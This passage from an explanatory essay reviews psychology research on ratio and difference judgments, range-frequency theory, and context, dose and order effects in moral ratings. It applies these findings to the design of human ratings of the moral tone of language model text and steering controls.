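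R = (s_A / s_B)ᵐ

The exponent m allows for the possibility that people use numbers unevenly, as the psychologist Fred Attneave had proposed in 1962. In ten later experiments on brightness, lightness and other qualities, Curtis, Rule and their associates found an average m of 1.47. At that value, someone who reports "seven times" has perceived a ratio of about 3.8.

With m fixed at 1.47, subtraction fitted better in all nine experiments. When Birnbaum estimated m from the data, it was above 3 in all but one. An exponent that high greatly weakens the two-operation theory, because a judgment of "seven times" would then correspond to a perceived ratio of less than 2. Over so narrow a range, true ratios and true differences put pairs in almost the same order.

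The experiment on likeableness gave the least clear result. It was the only one in which subtraction did not fit better when m was fixed at 3. Birnbaum also acknowledged that a null hypothesis is awkward to defend, since no experiment can rule out a very small effect of the instructions.

A year later, Rule, Curtis and Mullin reported the opposite result for heaviness, with people ranking pairs of weights differently for "ratios" and "differences". They had given each group a different benchmark weight for the "ratio" task and compared answers across groups. Mellers and colleagues used the same eight weights, from 20 to 290 grams, but had each person judge every combination. Of the 24 participants, 21 ranked the pairs much the same way for both tasks. Only one of the other three clearly used two rankings, and this person had numbered the weights from 1 to 8 and calculated the answers.

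In a second experiment, Mellers and colleagues gave separate groups different benchmarks and different examples of possible answers. The ratio model fitted the data from some combinations of groups but not others. The two rankings in the earlier study could therefore have arisen because its groups used numbers differently.

The effect also occurs when people don't answer with numbers. Rose and Birnbaum (1975), in *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, had people divide a line to show either the ratio or the difference between two numerals, and the two sets of answers were nearly identical. Line length seems to be an exception, since a 1975 study found that people used both ratios and differences to compare lengths. Birnbaum suggests this is because a length is already a distance between two points, and so has a natural zero.

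### From 4 times to 64 times

If "ratios" are labels for gaps, people's answers should change when an experimenter offers them different labels. Hardin and Birnbaum tested this with 50 students, who compared the prestige of occupations in 49 pairs. One group saw example answers ranging from "one fourth" to "four times", and the other saw examples from "one sixty-fourth" to "64 times". The instructions encouraged both groups to use any other numbers they thought appropriate.

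The median student in the first group judged a physician 4 times as prestigious as a trash collector. In the second group, the median was 64 times. Only three of the 26 students in the first group gave ratios above 4, and only two of the 24 in the second gave ratios below 16. The geometric means, 3.95 and 41.4, are a little closer but still differ by a factor of about ten.

If both groups judged by subtraction, their answers to the "difference" question and both versions of the "ratio" question lead to nearly the same scale values. The table shows these values for six of the twelve occupations. Hardin and Birnbaum set the ends of each scale at 0 and 10.

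| Occupation | From "differences" | From "ratios", examples up to 4 | From "ratios", examples up to 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Nurse | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Police officer | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Plumber | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Factory worker | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Trash collector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The "ratios" in the second group were roughly the cubes of those in the first. An occupation halfway up the scale would be 2 times as prestigious as trash collecting for the first group and 8 times as prestigious for the second, though both groups see it as halfway. A supporter of the ratio theory would have to explain which number is the true ratio.

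The examples had a weaker effect in the experiment with lifted weights. People who saw examples up to 4 gave the most extreme pair an average of 11, well above the largest example, and those who saw examples up to 32 gave it an average of 25. People's sense of heaviness may constrain their answers more than their sense of prestige does, though the participants and procedures also differed.

One response is to offer no examples and let people choose their own numbers. Hardin and Birnbaum cite work by Mellers that did this. The answers varied enormously and still depended on how the items were spaced. People who chose a certain range of numbers also behaved like people whom an experimenter had nudged toward that range. Hardin and Birnbaum think "ratios" of prestige looked stable in earlier research only because the items and the available answers had stayed much the same.

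### How subtraction can produce a logarithm

The subtractive theory can explain why category ratings are often a roughly logarithmic function of magnitude estimates. Suppose three texts have scale values of 1, 2 and 3, and the benchmark has a value of 0. A rater who gives category ratings reports 1, 2 and 3. When asked for magnitude estimates, the same rater subtracts the benchmark's value from each text's and again gets 1, 2 and 3, but reports these differences with numbers that double at each step.

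| Text | Scale value | Category rating | Magnitude estimate | Estimate after examples with larger numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 8 | 512 |

The category ratings are exactly the base-2 logarithms of the magnitude estimates in the fourth column. Their relation to the larger numbers in the last column is also logarithmic and differs only in its constant. This rater perceived three equal steps and only subtracted, so the curve comes entirely from the judgment function. It also differs from Fechner's logarithm, because the table contains no physical stimulus.

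The doubling may come from the instructions. In several of the experiments Birnbaum reanalysed, the examples of "ratio" answers were 12.5, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, where 100 meant the two items were equal. Someone who treats these as seven evenly spaced categories will produce an exponential judgment function. Differently spaced examples should produce different curves. According to Birnbaum (1982), the curve's exact shape depends on the stimuli and responses in the experiment, while scale values from the subtractive model depend much less on them.

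A rater who has impressions of 2, 4 and 8 but compresses them on a 7-point scale could also produce the ratings and estimates in the table. Choosing between the two accounts requires further evidence, such as how the rater orders pairs under both instructions.

### Marks's two kinds of scale

Marks (1974), in *On scales of sensation*, argues that both methods can be valid because one measures how intense a sensation is and the other measures how dissimilar two sensations are. Suppose a listener rates the loudness of three sounds as 1, 2 and 3. Although the ratings are equally spaced, the same listener will say that the second sound is more like the third than like the first. According to Marks, the listener has switched from judging intensity to judging dissimilarity.

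The two scales are usually related by a square root. If I is intensity, the dissimilarity of two sounds is proportional to

√I_A − √I_B

For loudnesses of 1, 2 and 3, the two steps are then 0.41 and 0.32. This rule compresses large values less than a logarithm does. Magnitude estimates of 2, 4 and 8 are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, but under Marks's rule the second step is about 1.4 times as large as the first.

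Marks supports the intensity scale with evidence from a 1972 experiment that required no numerical answers. Listeners heard tones at different pressures in each ear and said only which of two combinations was louder. Their choices fitted a rule in which the loudness in one ear adds to the loudness in the other. On the resulting scale, loudness grew as sound pressure raised to a power of about 0.5. This is close to the median exponent of 0.54 from methods that ask for ratios, and well above the median of 0.27 from methods that ask for intervals.

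This is good evidence that an intensity scale is useful for loudness, though other scales are possible. The scale from interval methods can also describe how the ears combine sounds, but with a more complicated rule (the square root of the sum of the squares). Like Hagerty and Birnbaum, Marks relies partly on simplicity. The argument is also hard to apply to value tone, because two sentences that condemn a lie may not add up the way sounds in two ears do.

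Birnbaum's reanalysis counts against Marks's account of judgments about pairs. If "ratios" follow I_A/I_B and "differences" follow √I_A − √I_B, then the two-operation theory holds with m equal to 2, but the estimates of m were above 3 in eight of the nine experiments. A defender of Marks could answer that seeing two items side by side encourages people to judge dissimilarity whatever they are asked, and that magnitude estimates of single items might still reflect intensity.

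### Using "twice as moral" in a metric

None of these experiments measured value tone. If readers judge it as people judge likeableness and prestige, a developer can still learn something from ratings such as "twice as moral". For example, raters might say that recommending a note after denting a parked car supports honesty twice as strongly as listing the pros and cons, and that condemning the driver who leaves supports it four times as strongly as the list does. The order of the three answers would then be fairly reliable. On the subtractive theory, the answers would also be about equally spaced, because the logarithm of the rating rises by the same amount from each answer to the next.

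If the instructions had included much larger examples, the raters might have said "8 times" and "64 times". On a logarithmic scale, the condemnation would still be twice as far from the list of pros and cons as the recommendation is, but the recommendation would be rated 8 times as moral as the list instead of twice as moral. A developer should therefore give all raters the same examples, and should not compare "ratios" from surveys that used different ones.

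The problem is more serious when a metric combines several values. Mellers and colleagues criticise a method in policy analysis that treats "ratios" of importance as weights to multiply and add. If raters call honesty 4 times as important as politeness, honesty gets 80% of the weight in a two-value metric. If different examples lead them to say 64 times, honesty gets about 98%, even though their opinions may not have changed.

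Asking raters about differences is safer. They could say how much more strongly one answer supports honesty than another, or whether the change in tone between two answers is twice as large as the change between two others. The students who judged adjectives could make the second kind of comparison only after training, and some people in pilot work had failed to follow the instructions for such tasks. Raters might also compare how far two answers are from a neutral text, which would serve as a zero. They would first have to agree on which text is neutral, and people who disagree about a value may not agree on that.

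## How the surrounding examples change a moral rating

A label such as "very wrong" means little unless we know what the rater was comparing the act with. Chituc (2025) explains that ratings of immorality are relative, just as descriptions of size are. If someone has a small house and a big dog, nobody concludes that the dog is larger than the house.

*How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (Chituc, Crockett and Scholl, 2026) reports nine experiments showing that an act's moral rating can depend on what else the same person rates. When one group rated a humiliating prank and another rated an internationally recognised war crime involving murder, both on labelled scales, the prank came out at least as immoral as the war crime. When the same people rated both acts, they rated the war crime as worse.

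Presumably, people who read only about the prank compared it with other pranks, and people who read only about the war crime compared it with other atrocities. The prank could then seem terrible for a prank, while the war crime seemed fairly typical for a war crime. The strange result disappeared when participants used magnitude estimation with an explicit moral benchmark. They then rated the war crime as clearly worse, whether they judged the acts together or separately.

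Ratings of value tone could go wrong in the same way. One group might rate answers about the dented car while another rates answers about covering up a fatal accident. Each group might give its firmest answer a 6 out of 7 for honesty, even though anyone who read both would find one much firmer.

The mistake is easy to spot with a prank and a war crime, because everyone knows which is worse, but it is harder to spot in research on moral luck. This research asks whether people deserve more blame when a careless act happens to end badly, and many of the studies show the lucky and unlucky versions to separate groups. Chituc and colleagues report that when magnitude estimation replaces labelled scales in a recent study of moral luck, the results support essentially the opposite conclusion.

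Labels can also mean different things to different groups of people. In *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling*, Chituc and Scholl (2025) studied the claim that women experience anger more intensely than men. Across four experiments, women gave higher ratings than men on ordinary labelled scales, but the difference disappeared on the general Labeled Magnitude Scale, which taste researchers developed to compare people whose sensations differ in strength. The study was about emotion rather than value tone, but if religious and secular readers rate the same text differently, they may disagree about the text or about what "strongly" means.

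### Range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed an exact account of how a set of items affects ratings, called range-frequency theory. It assumes that raters compromise between two habits. They divide the range from the weakest item to the strongest into equal parts, and they try to use every category equally often. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, write the theory in this general form:

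G = aF(s) + bs + c

G is the rating, s is the item's scale value, and F(s) is the item's rank in the set. The numbers a, b and c depend on the set, the response scale and the strength of the two habits. Ratings follow scale values in a straight line if a is zero, and depend only on rank if b is zero.

For a worked example, it helps to put both parts on a scale from 0 to 1:

P = w(s − min)/(max − min) + (1 − w)(rank − 1)/(N − 1)

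The first fraction is the item's place in the range, and the second is its place by rank, counting from the weakest of N items. The weight w sets how much the range matters. On a 7-point scale, the rating is 1 + 6P.

For example, an answer that recommends leaving a note on the dented car might have a scale value of 4. The table shows its rating in three sets of six answers, with w set to 0.5 for simplicity.

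| Scale values of the answers shown | Place in range | Place by rank | Rating of the answer at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 0, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

The first two sets have the same weakest and strongest answers, but the recommendation's rating drops by 1.8 points when most of the other answers are harsher. The third set replaces the first set's strongest answer with a milder one, which raises the recommendation's rating by 1.2 points. The reader's impression of the recommendation is the same in all three rows.

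In Parducci's *The relativism of absolute judgements* (*Scientific American*, 1968), people rated the same misdeeds more leniently when the others on the list were mostly serious than when they were mostly minor.

### Does the item look different, or only its number?

Context could change how wrong an act seems, or only the number people give it. Mellers and Birnbaum separated these two possibilities by asking people to judge the darkness of squares of irregular dots. Everyone saw the same six patterns, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots. Some people also saw five patterns with few dots (14 to 23), and others saw five with many (47 to 77).

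In the first experiment, 883 students judged the patterns one at a time, by category rating or magnitude estimation. Going from 12 to 18 dots and from 60 to 90 both multiply the number by 1.5, so Fechner's law predicts equal differences in ratings. The difference was larger between 12 and 18 dots when most patterns were light, and larger between 60 and 90 when most were dark. An experimenter who used only one of these sets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the curve, and the error would have depended on the five extra patterns in the set.

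The effect of surrounding examples remained large even on a 100-point scale, although Parducci had found that increasing the number of response categories reduces it and increasing the number of distinct items strengthens it. Surrounding examples affected magnitude estimates in much the same way as category ratings.

In the second experiment, 80 other people judged the "difference" or the "ratio" in darkness within 121 pairs of the same patterns. If the extra patterns had changed how dark the six shared ones looked, the two sets should have produced different orders of pairs. Instead, the orders were similar, and the scale values from the subtractive model were nearly identical. The extra patterns seem to have changed the judgment function but not the impressions of darkness.

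If the same is true of value tone, judgments of differences between texts should give more stable spacing than ratings of single texts. But in the third experiment, when people compared the darkness of dot patterns with the size of circles, the range and spacing of the dot patterns did affect the scale values. Mellers and Birnbaum suggest that people compare unlike things, such as a crime and its punishment, by judging each one's position within its own set. Drawing a line to match the severity of a penalty also compares unlike things, so replacing numbers with lines may not remove the effect of context. A developer also can't assume that raters have a stable answer to whether a text is more honest than it is polite.

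### The same sentence, four times stricter

Context also has large effects on judgments of punishment. In two experiments in *Sentencing, severity, and social norms* (2013), people judged the same sentence to be about four times stricter when it was the second longest under consideration than when it was the fifth longest.

Rank alone could produce an effect of this size. Among six prison terms, the second longest is longer than four of the other five, and the fifth longest is longer than only one. Someone who scored strictness by counting the shorter terms would therefore score the second longest four times as high as the fifth. If place in the range counted for half, as in the first two rows of the table above, the positions would be 0.6 and 0.3, a ratio of two. For comparison, under the square-root law for prison terms, a term would have to be sixteen times as long to seem four times as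 severe.

People can also judge an act against what they believe others do, even when the text gives no other examples. In another study in the same paper, participants answered questions about their own illegal downloading of software. On average, they believed that 84% of people did it more than they did. Their beliefs about where they ranked were typically inaccurate, but how serious they thought their own downloading was, and how much it concerned them, depended on those beliefs and not on how much they downloaded.

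Raters of model text may likewise judge it against other text they have read. Someone used to chatbots that lecture could find a firm recommendation mild, while someone who expects a neutral list of options could find it preachy. Showing each rater only one text would remove the influence of the other texts in the study, but not that of texts the rater has read elsewhere.

### When unethical proposals become rare

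The mix of items can also change during a study. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested what happens when unethical research proposals become rare. They first had 361 people online read short descriptions of experiments and rate on a 7-point scale whether researchers should be allowed to conduct them. They used these ratings to select 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical proposals. One ethical proposal was to ask participants to list cities they would like to visit. An ambiguous one was to give participants a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. An unethical one was to ask participants to lick frozen human feces.

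84 Harvard students acted as ethics reviewers and approved or rejected 240 proposals each. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the rest, it fell in stages from a third in the first 96 trials to about 4% in the last 72. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals in the final 48 trials than in the first 48. Students who saw a constant share did not change how often they rejected ambiguous proposals.

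Levari and colleagues conclude that the students' concept of "unethical" had expanded. Range-frequency theory predicts the same shift from the change in how proposals ranked against each other. At the start, a middling ambiguous proposal was worse than about half of the proposals. If 4% of the proposals in the last trials were unethical and the rest were split evenly between ethical and ambiguous, the same proposal was then worse than about 72% of them. The range changed little, because a few very unethical proposals still appeared. A student who tried to use both buttons about equally often would therefore have to reject milder proposals.

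Students could only answer "approve" or "reject", so the experiment can't show whether ambiguous proposals came to seem worse or students became more willing to reject them. The effect seems robust mainly because of experiments in which people decided whether dots were blue. There it persisted despite warnings, instructions to be consistent and payment for consistency, although payment weakened it. Levari and colleagues did not test these measures with the proposals.

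An independent test of the ethics result would be useful. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on a site where researchers propose replications, nominates the study for replication and includes a call for collaborators.

The risk that surrounding examples will distort ratings of model text is greatest in a long project. If each new version of a model gives fewer condemning answers, raters may start to label answers "condemning" that they would earlier have labeled "not condemning", and the model's improvement will look smaller than it is. Mixing old answers in with the new ones would reveal this change in the raters' standard.

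### How the chosen settings bend the curve

An experimenter studying a steering control has to choose which coefficients to show raters. Suppose that raters' impressions are exactly linear in the coefficient and that their ratings follow range-frequency theory with w = 0.5. The table shows their ratings at the three coefficients that every design includes.

| Settings shown | Rating at 0 | Rating at 4 | Rating at 8 | Apparent curve |
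| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 1 | 4.9 | 7 | Flattens |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 4.0 | 7 | Straight |
| 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 3.1 | 7 | Steepens |

With the same model, texts and readers, the first design would suggest diminishing returns and the last the opposite. None of the experiments above measured value tone, so the sizes of these shifts are only illustrative, but their direction follows from readers' tendency to use all the rating categories.

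Evenly spaced settings also bias the ratings, because rank then rises in a straight line with the coefficient and pulls the ratings toward a straight line whatever the impressions are. If the settings double each time, rank rises by the same amount with each doubling, as a logarithm does. With linear impressions and settings of 1, 2, 4 and 8, a rater who attended only to the range would give 1, 1.9, 3.6 and 7, and the last step would be four times the first. If rank counts for half the rating, the ratings are 1, 2.4, 4.3 and 7, and the last step is about 1.9 times the first. A doubling series still helps to distinguish a logarithm from a power law, but the ratings will look more logarithmic than the impressions are.

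The range of examples raters see matters when someone compares two controls. One model's strongest setting might produce a firm recommendation, while another's produces a harsh condemnation. If separate groups rate the two models, both settings may get a 7, and the two controls will seem to change the tone by the same amount.

An experimenter can check for these effects by copying the design of the dot experiment. Two groups rate the same core texts, but one group also sees many mild texts and the other many strong ones. If the ratings of the core texts form differently shaped curves in the two groups, at least part of the shape comes from the context.

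### What a benchmark repairs

Benchmarks give separate groups of raters a common point of comparison. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* used six in a study of 151 students, who rated the wrongness of actions from 0 to 100. The benchmarks included a noise disturbance at 1, a stabbing that causes injury at 20, a stabbing that causes death at 35, and a bomb that kills 20 people at 70. A student who read only about a prank would have found it hard to rate it 60, because that would put it far above a fatal stabbing.

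However, raters also learn from six benchmarks how to space their answers. The benchmark scores came from an earlier national survey of crime severity, so a student who placed new acts between them partly reproduced that survey's curve. This is useful for comparing scores from different groups, but a single benchmark is better for discovering the shape of the curve.

Giving raters a single benchmark does not remove the effects of spacing. In the dot experiment, everyone who gave magnitude estimates had a standard pattern with a score of 100, and the extra patterns still bent the curve. People also gave much higher numbers when the sample answers in the instructions went as high as 900 than when they stopped at 300, and the same happened with occupational prestige. The choice of benchmark may matter too, since people distinguish less between two transgressions when they start from the worse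 one, according to *Reluctance to Downplay*.

Magnitude estimation can also be less precise than category rating. When Mellers and Birnbaum compared groups of equal size, category ratings generally separated the dot patterns more clearly, relative to how much people disagreed.

A benchmark also doesn't turn the answers into true ratios. True ratios multiply, so if one text seems three times as strong as a second, and the second seems four times as strong as a third, the first should seem twelve times as strong as the third. Mellers and Birnbaum checked this with dot patterns, across groups that had different benchmarks. Multiplying the answers implied that the 90-dot pattern should seem about 16 times as dark as the 12-dot pattern, but people whose benchmark was the 12-dot pattern rated the 90-dot pattern about 7.5 times as dark on average.

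When each person judged pairs with many different standards, their answers multiplied roughly as ratios should. This does not prove that people perceive ratios, because people who subtract and report each difference on an exponential scale also give answers that multiply. Ranking a war crime above a prank requires only the order of the numbers, but a claim that the war crime is 50 times worse also depends on the benchmark, the examples in the instructions and the other acts in the study.

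## How judgments respond to more or less of the same act

A steering control is supposed to change how strongly a text expresses one value, but most of the experiments on crimes, adjectives and occupations compared items of different kinds. Some psychologists have instead varied only the amount of the same kind of act, for example by asking people to judge someone who punches one person or twenty. These experiments can test whether a single curve relating amount to judgment would work for all values. If it did, the same change in amount would affect judgments equally for every kind of wrong, for both praise and blame, and regardless of which of two acts people judged first.

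### Harmful acts and impure acts

Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, compared harmful acts with purity violations, acts that people consider disgusting, degrading or sacrilegious. In three studies, 426 US adults rated the wrongness of these acts from 0 to 100. Each act had a low-dose and a high-dose version, and the same pairs of doses appeared in both domains. For example, the harmful acts included throwing a small or large rock at a farm animal, and pricking a colleague and drawing a single drop or a teaspoon of blood. The purity violations included eating a small or large amount of flesh from a dead person, and pouring a single drop or a teaspoon of sterile urine into a colleague's drink.

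The table shows how much the ratings rose from the low dose to the high dose, both in points and in standard deviations (d).

| Study | People | Rise for harm | Rise for purity | d for harm | d for purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 3 (very small doses) | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Rottman and Young explain this with their mere-trace hypothesis that people judge a purity violation mainly by whether any of it happened. In its strict form, the hypothesis describes a step function with a threshold just above zero. The ratings don't fit that form, because the higher dose made purity violations seem slightly worse in all three studies. Rottman and Young accept that the two domains may differ only in degree.

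Two doses per act are also too few to show the shape of a curve, since a straight line, a logarithm and a power law can all pass through the same two points. Judgments of harm and purity might follow the same type of curve, but more steeply for harm.

### Is the difference real?

Ratings of purity violations might have less room to rise on a bounded scale if people already consider these acts very wrong. Rottman and Young guarded against this by choosing harmful and impure acts that were about equally wrong on average. *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity* (Boots, 2025), a master's project with 314 participants, provides better evidence. To test whether purity violations seem insensitive to dose only because they are bizarre, Boots added harmful acts that are also bizarre, such as throwing a microwave at a cow.

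From the low dose to the high dose, average wrongness rose from 68.5 to 80.2 for ordinary harm, from 72.7 to 81.9 for bizarre harm, and from 73.4 to 75.3 for purity. Bizarre harm started at almost the same level as purity but rose by 9 points, compared with 2 for purity, so neither strangeness nor a lack of room at the top of the scale explains most of the difference between harm and purity. The increase for ordinary harm would also remain larger than the increase for purity on any scale that kept the averages in the same order, because both purity averages lie between the two ordinary harm averages.

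The purity ratings varied more, though, with a standard deviation of about 32 at the high dose, compared with 24 for harm. Some people may have rated these acts near 100 at either dose, while others saw little wrong with them. If so, the average stayed flat partly because the first group's ratings could not go much higher.

*The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, a replication by Adetula, Forscher and colleagues, analysed ratings from 783 people in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania. Average wrongness rose from 79.3 to 84.8 for harm but only from 86.6 to 87.5 for purity. The purity ratings started above where the harm ratings ended, so this replication is more open to the objection that purity ratings rose less because they had less room left on the scale.

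Rottman and Young's statistical model had assumed that dose affects every person and every item equally. When Adetula and colleagues also reanalysed the original data without this assumption, the difference between harm and purity was no longer statistically significant in the third study. It remained significant across all three studies, at 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 11.9). Conclusions in this field can also depend on whether researchers treat rating categories as equally spaced. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) describes a null result about intent, harm and purity that became significant when analysed without that assumption.

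A different objection is that the doses were equal in physical terms but not in the harm they added. Punching twenty people instead of one adds nineteen victims, while cutting a thicker slice of a corpse adds no victims. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reports that people perceive suffering even in acts that researchers designed to be victimless, such as rubbing feces on a Bible. The African data fit this objection, since the higher dose raised ratings of harmfulness by 7.4 points for harmful acts and by only 1.7 for impure ones. Judgments of wrongness may therefore vary with perceived harm in much the same way in both domains, even though they vary differently with physical dose.

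Powell and Horne (2017), in *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude*, also concluded that people represent severity as one magnitude across moral domains. They based this on how long people took to decide which of two violations was more severe, for every pair from a set of 20. This is compatible with Rottman and Young's results, because the same increase in an act can add more severity in one domain than in another even if people judge both on the same scale.

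If tone works like wrongness, strengthening a sentence by the same amount could greatly change how firmly a text seems to oppose cruelty but only slightly change how firmly it seems to oppose sacrilege. (This would add to any unevenness in how well steering works for different values.) The prediction about tone is an inference, because these participants judged acts, not the tone of texts about them. The two judgments can also affect each other. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2025) reports experiments with 3,081 people in which softer wording influenced how they judged bribery and fraud. A study of tone therefore has to measure judgments of the text and the act separately.

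### Praise and blame

Value tone runs from rejection to endorsement, so it matters whether people are equally sensitive to amounts on both sides of neutral. In *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, Tan, Anderson and Basu ran four experiments with 1,617 people. Each participant read about two agents who did the same kind of thing in different amounts. Some participants read about good acts and rated how much more praiseworthy the second agent was, from 1 (equally) to 7 (much more). The others read about bad acts and rated how much more blameworthy the second agent was on the same scale.

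| Amounts compared | Good act | Bad act | Difference in praise | Difference in blame | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 and 520 cans of food (one of three scenarios) | Donating | Stealing | 3.33 | 2.65 | 0.41 |
| $250 and $350 | Donating | Stealing | 2.94 | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| 100 and 200 hours of work on walls | Removing graffiti | Spraying graffiti | 3.71 | 2.77 | 0.48 |
| 400 and 700 animals | Rescuing | Killing in product tests | 3.49 | 3.00 | 0.24 |

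The same numerical difference affected praise more than blame every time. Tan and colleagues think this is because people judge bad acts more by feeling and good acts more by reasoning, and feelings change little with quantity. In an earlier experiment they cite, people who saw cute photos of pandas offered about as much money to save one panda as to save four, while people who saw dots instead of photos offered much more for four.

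The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In the graffiti experiment, participants rated how they had reached their answers on a scale from 1 (rational) to 7 (emotional). The average was 2.38 for blame and 1.87 for praise, so both groups thought they had mostly reasoned. Participants who rated their answers as more emotional tended to distinguish less between the agents, but this is only a correlation. The explanation also implies a larger asymmetry among people who care more about the issue. In the experiment about animals, the asymmetry was larger among these people, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061).

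A ceiling effect is unlikely, because all the averages were in the lower half of the scale. The question also didn't require anyone to play down a theft, since it asked how much *more* blameworthy the worse thief was. A more serious possibility is that "much more blameworthy" and "much more praiseworthy" mean differences of different sizes. Bad acts range as far as murder, so an extra $100 of theft may look trivial by comparison. Separate groups rated praise and blame, and the experiments on pranks and war crimes showed that ratings from separate groups can mislead in this way.

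Other studies have found the opposite asymmetry. As Tan and colleagues recount, Klein and Epley found in 2014 that people thought better of someone who gave $10 than of someone who gave nothing, but giving $20 did not raise their opinion further. Gneezy and Epley found in the same year that people judged broken promises harshly but gave no extra credit for exceeding a promise. Tan and colleagues suggest that the results differ because participants in those studies judged one agent in isolation, while their own participants compared two. In another of Klein and Epley's experiments, people judged the same agent repeatedly, and their ratings changed linearly with the amount for both good and bad acts.

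It would therefore be too early to build a curve for value tone that is steeper on the endorsement side. Some answers also don't clearly belong on one side. For example, an answer that condemns driving away after denting a car blames the driver but also endorses honesty.

### Moving up and moving down in severity

Amanda Geiser, Ike Silver and Deborah Small found that the gap between people's judgments of a lesser and a greater act depends on which they judge first. Their paper, *Reluctance to Downplay*, reports seven experiments with 6,075 US participants. In one, 585 people set prison sentences for pairs of crimes, such as armed robbery of one store and of several. Those who judged the single robbery first gave it 9.8 years on average and the several robberies 14.4, a rise of 4.6. Those who judged the several robberies first gave them 11.9 years and the single one 10.6, a drop of 1.3.

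Across the three types of crime in that experiment, people raised the sentence by an average of 6.5 years when they went from the less serious crime in a pair to the more serious one, and lowered it by an average of 2.3 years when they went the other way. They gave both crimes the same sentence 23% of the time when the less serious crime came first and 63% of the time when the more serious one did.

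This is awkward for any single curve. Suppose a function f turns the severity x of a crime into a judgment. The distance between two crimes is then

f(x₂) − f(x₁)

which is the same whichever crime a person reads first. This is true of a straight line, a logarithm, a power law and a step function, and renumbering the severity of the crimes changes nothing. Someone who went up by the first group's average step and came down by the second group's would end with 13.1 years for the single robbery instead of 9.8. A formula that fits both groups has to include the order of judgment as well as the severity.

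The experimenters checked whether the response scale caused this asymmetry, since a sentence can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. They excluded very long sentences and also asked for punishment ratings from 1 to 11. On that scale, about 85% of first ratings were above the midpoint, which left more room to go down than up. People still raised their ratings by 0.38 points and lowered them by only 0.18.

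Another experiment removed the effect of order by showing both cases side by side. People answered "equal" 35% of the time when asked which case deserved *more* punishment, and 60% of the time when asked which deserved *less*. Range-frequency theory can't explain this difference, because both groups saw the same cases. When asked about wrongness instead, most people called the two cases equally wrong under either wording (77% and 85%), even though the pairs included killing one person and killing three. Asking about wrongness instead of punishment thus changed the answers more than asking about "less" instead of "more".

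To test whether people fail to notice the difference when they move down, or notice it and don't say so, experimenters asked 1,573 people about two drunk drivers, one who had killed one pedestrian and one who had killed three. Some said what punishment the drivers should receive, and others said what a court would give them. The table shows how often people answered "equal".

| Question | Asked which gets more | Asked which gets less |
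| --- | --- | --- |
| What should happen | 27% | 46% |
| What would happen in court | 13% | 17% |

The wording mattered much less when people predicted a court's decision, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that people can see the difference in severity in either direction but don't want to seem to excuse a killing. That reluctance is part of the judgment function, not the impression. The experimenters acknowledge that the effect might instead arise because questions about what should happen feel more subjective. It may also sound odd to call one terrible act "less bad" than another, regardless of what that implies about the speaker's morals.

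The reluctance has a social basis. In the last experiment, participants rated the morality of someone who compared two celebrities accused of sexual assault. They rated the speaker as more moral for saying that the worse offender deserved much more punishment (5.5 out of 7) than for denying it (3.6). But they rated the speaker as less moral for making the same comparison by saying that the milder offender deserved much *less* punishment (4.4) than for denying it (5.2).

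The asymmetry also tended to be larger for acts where people thought that a lack of concern would reveal a bad person (a rank correlation of 0.88, though across only 12 types of wrongdoing). For school shootings, the share of "equal" answers was 25 percentage points higher when the question asked which case deserved less punishment. For denting cars, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant.

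Ratings of tone may suffer less from this problem. Someone who says that one answer condemns a hit-and-run driver less firmly than another is describing a text, which is more like predicting a court's decision than passing sentence. But this is untested, and the wording of the question could remove the advantage. Raters are more likely to take a moral stand when asked "Which answer is less honest?" than when asked "Which answer condemns driving off less strongly?" Raters who see the firmest answer first may still report smaller gaps, especially on grave subjects, and an experimenter who always shows answers from mild to firm would miss this effect.

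### Several wrongs in one judgment

Real answers often contain more than one value statement, and a metric has to combine them. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, tested how people judge combinations of immoral acts. First, 81 students rated 16 acts separately on a 9-point scale of wrongness. Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth averaged 1.2, pocketing a tip left for a waitress 5.2, and poisoning a neighbour's barking dog 8.1. Other students then rated how wrong it would be to do both acts in a pair.

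If people add or average, the judgment of a pair is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + c

where s₁ and s₂ are the values of the two acts, w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights, and c is a constant. Replacing one act with a worse one should then change the judgment by the same amount, whatever the other act is. It did not. The replacement made less difference when the other act was serious, and 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment showed this pattern individually.

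Ratings crowded together at the "seriously wrong" end of the scale would produce the same pattern, so Birnbaum checked for this in several ways. The pattern remained after he removed every pair that contained one of the two worst acts, and after he rescaled the answers mathematically. It also remained in a second experiment with 38 students, where the top label was "extremely evil", which left more room for serious wrongs.

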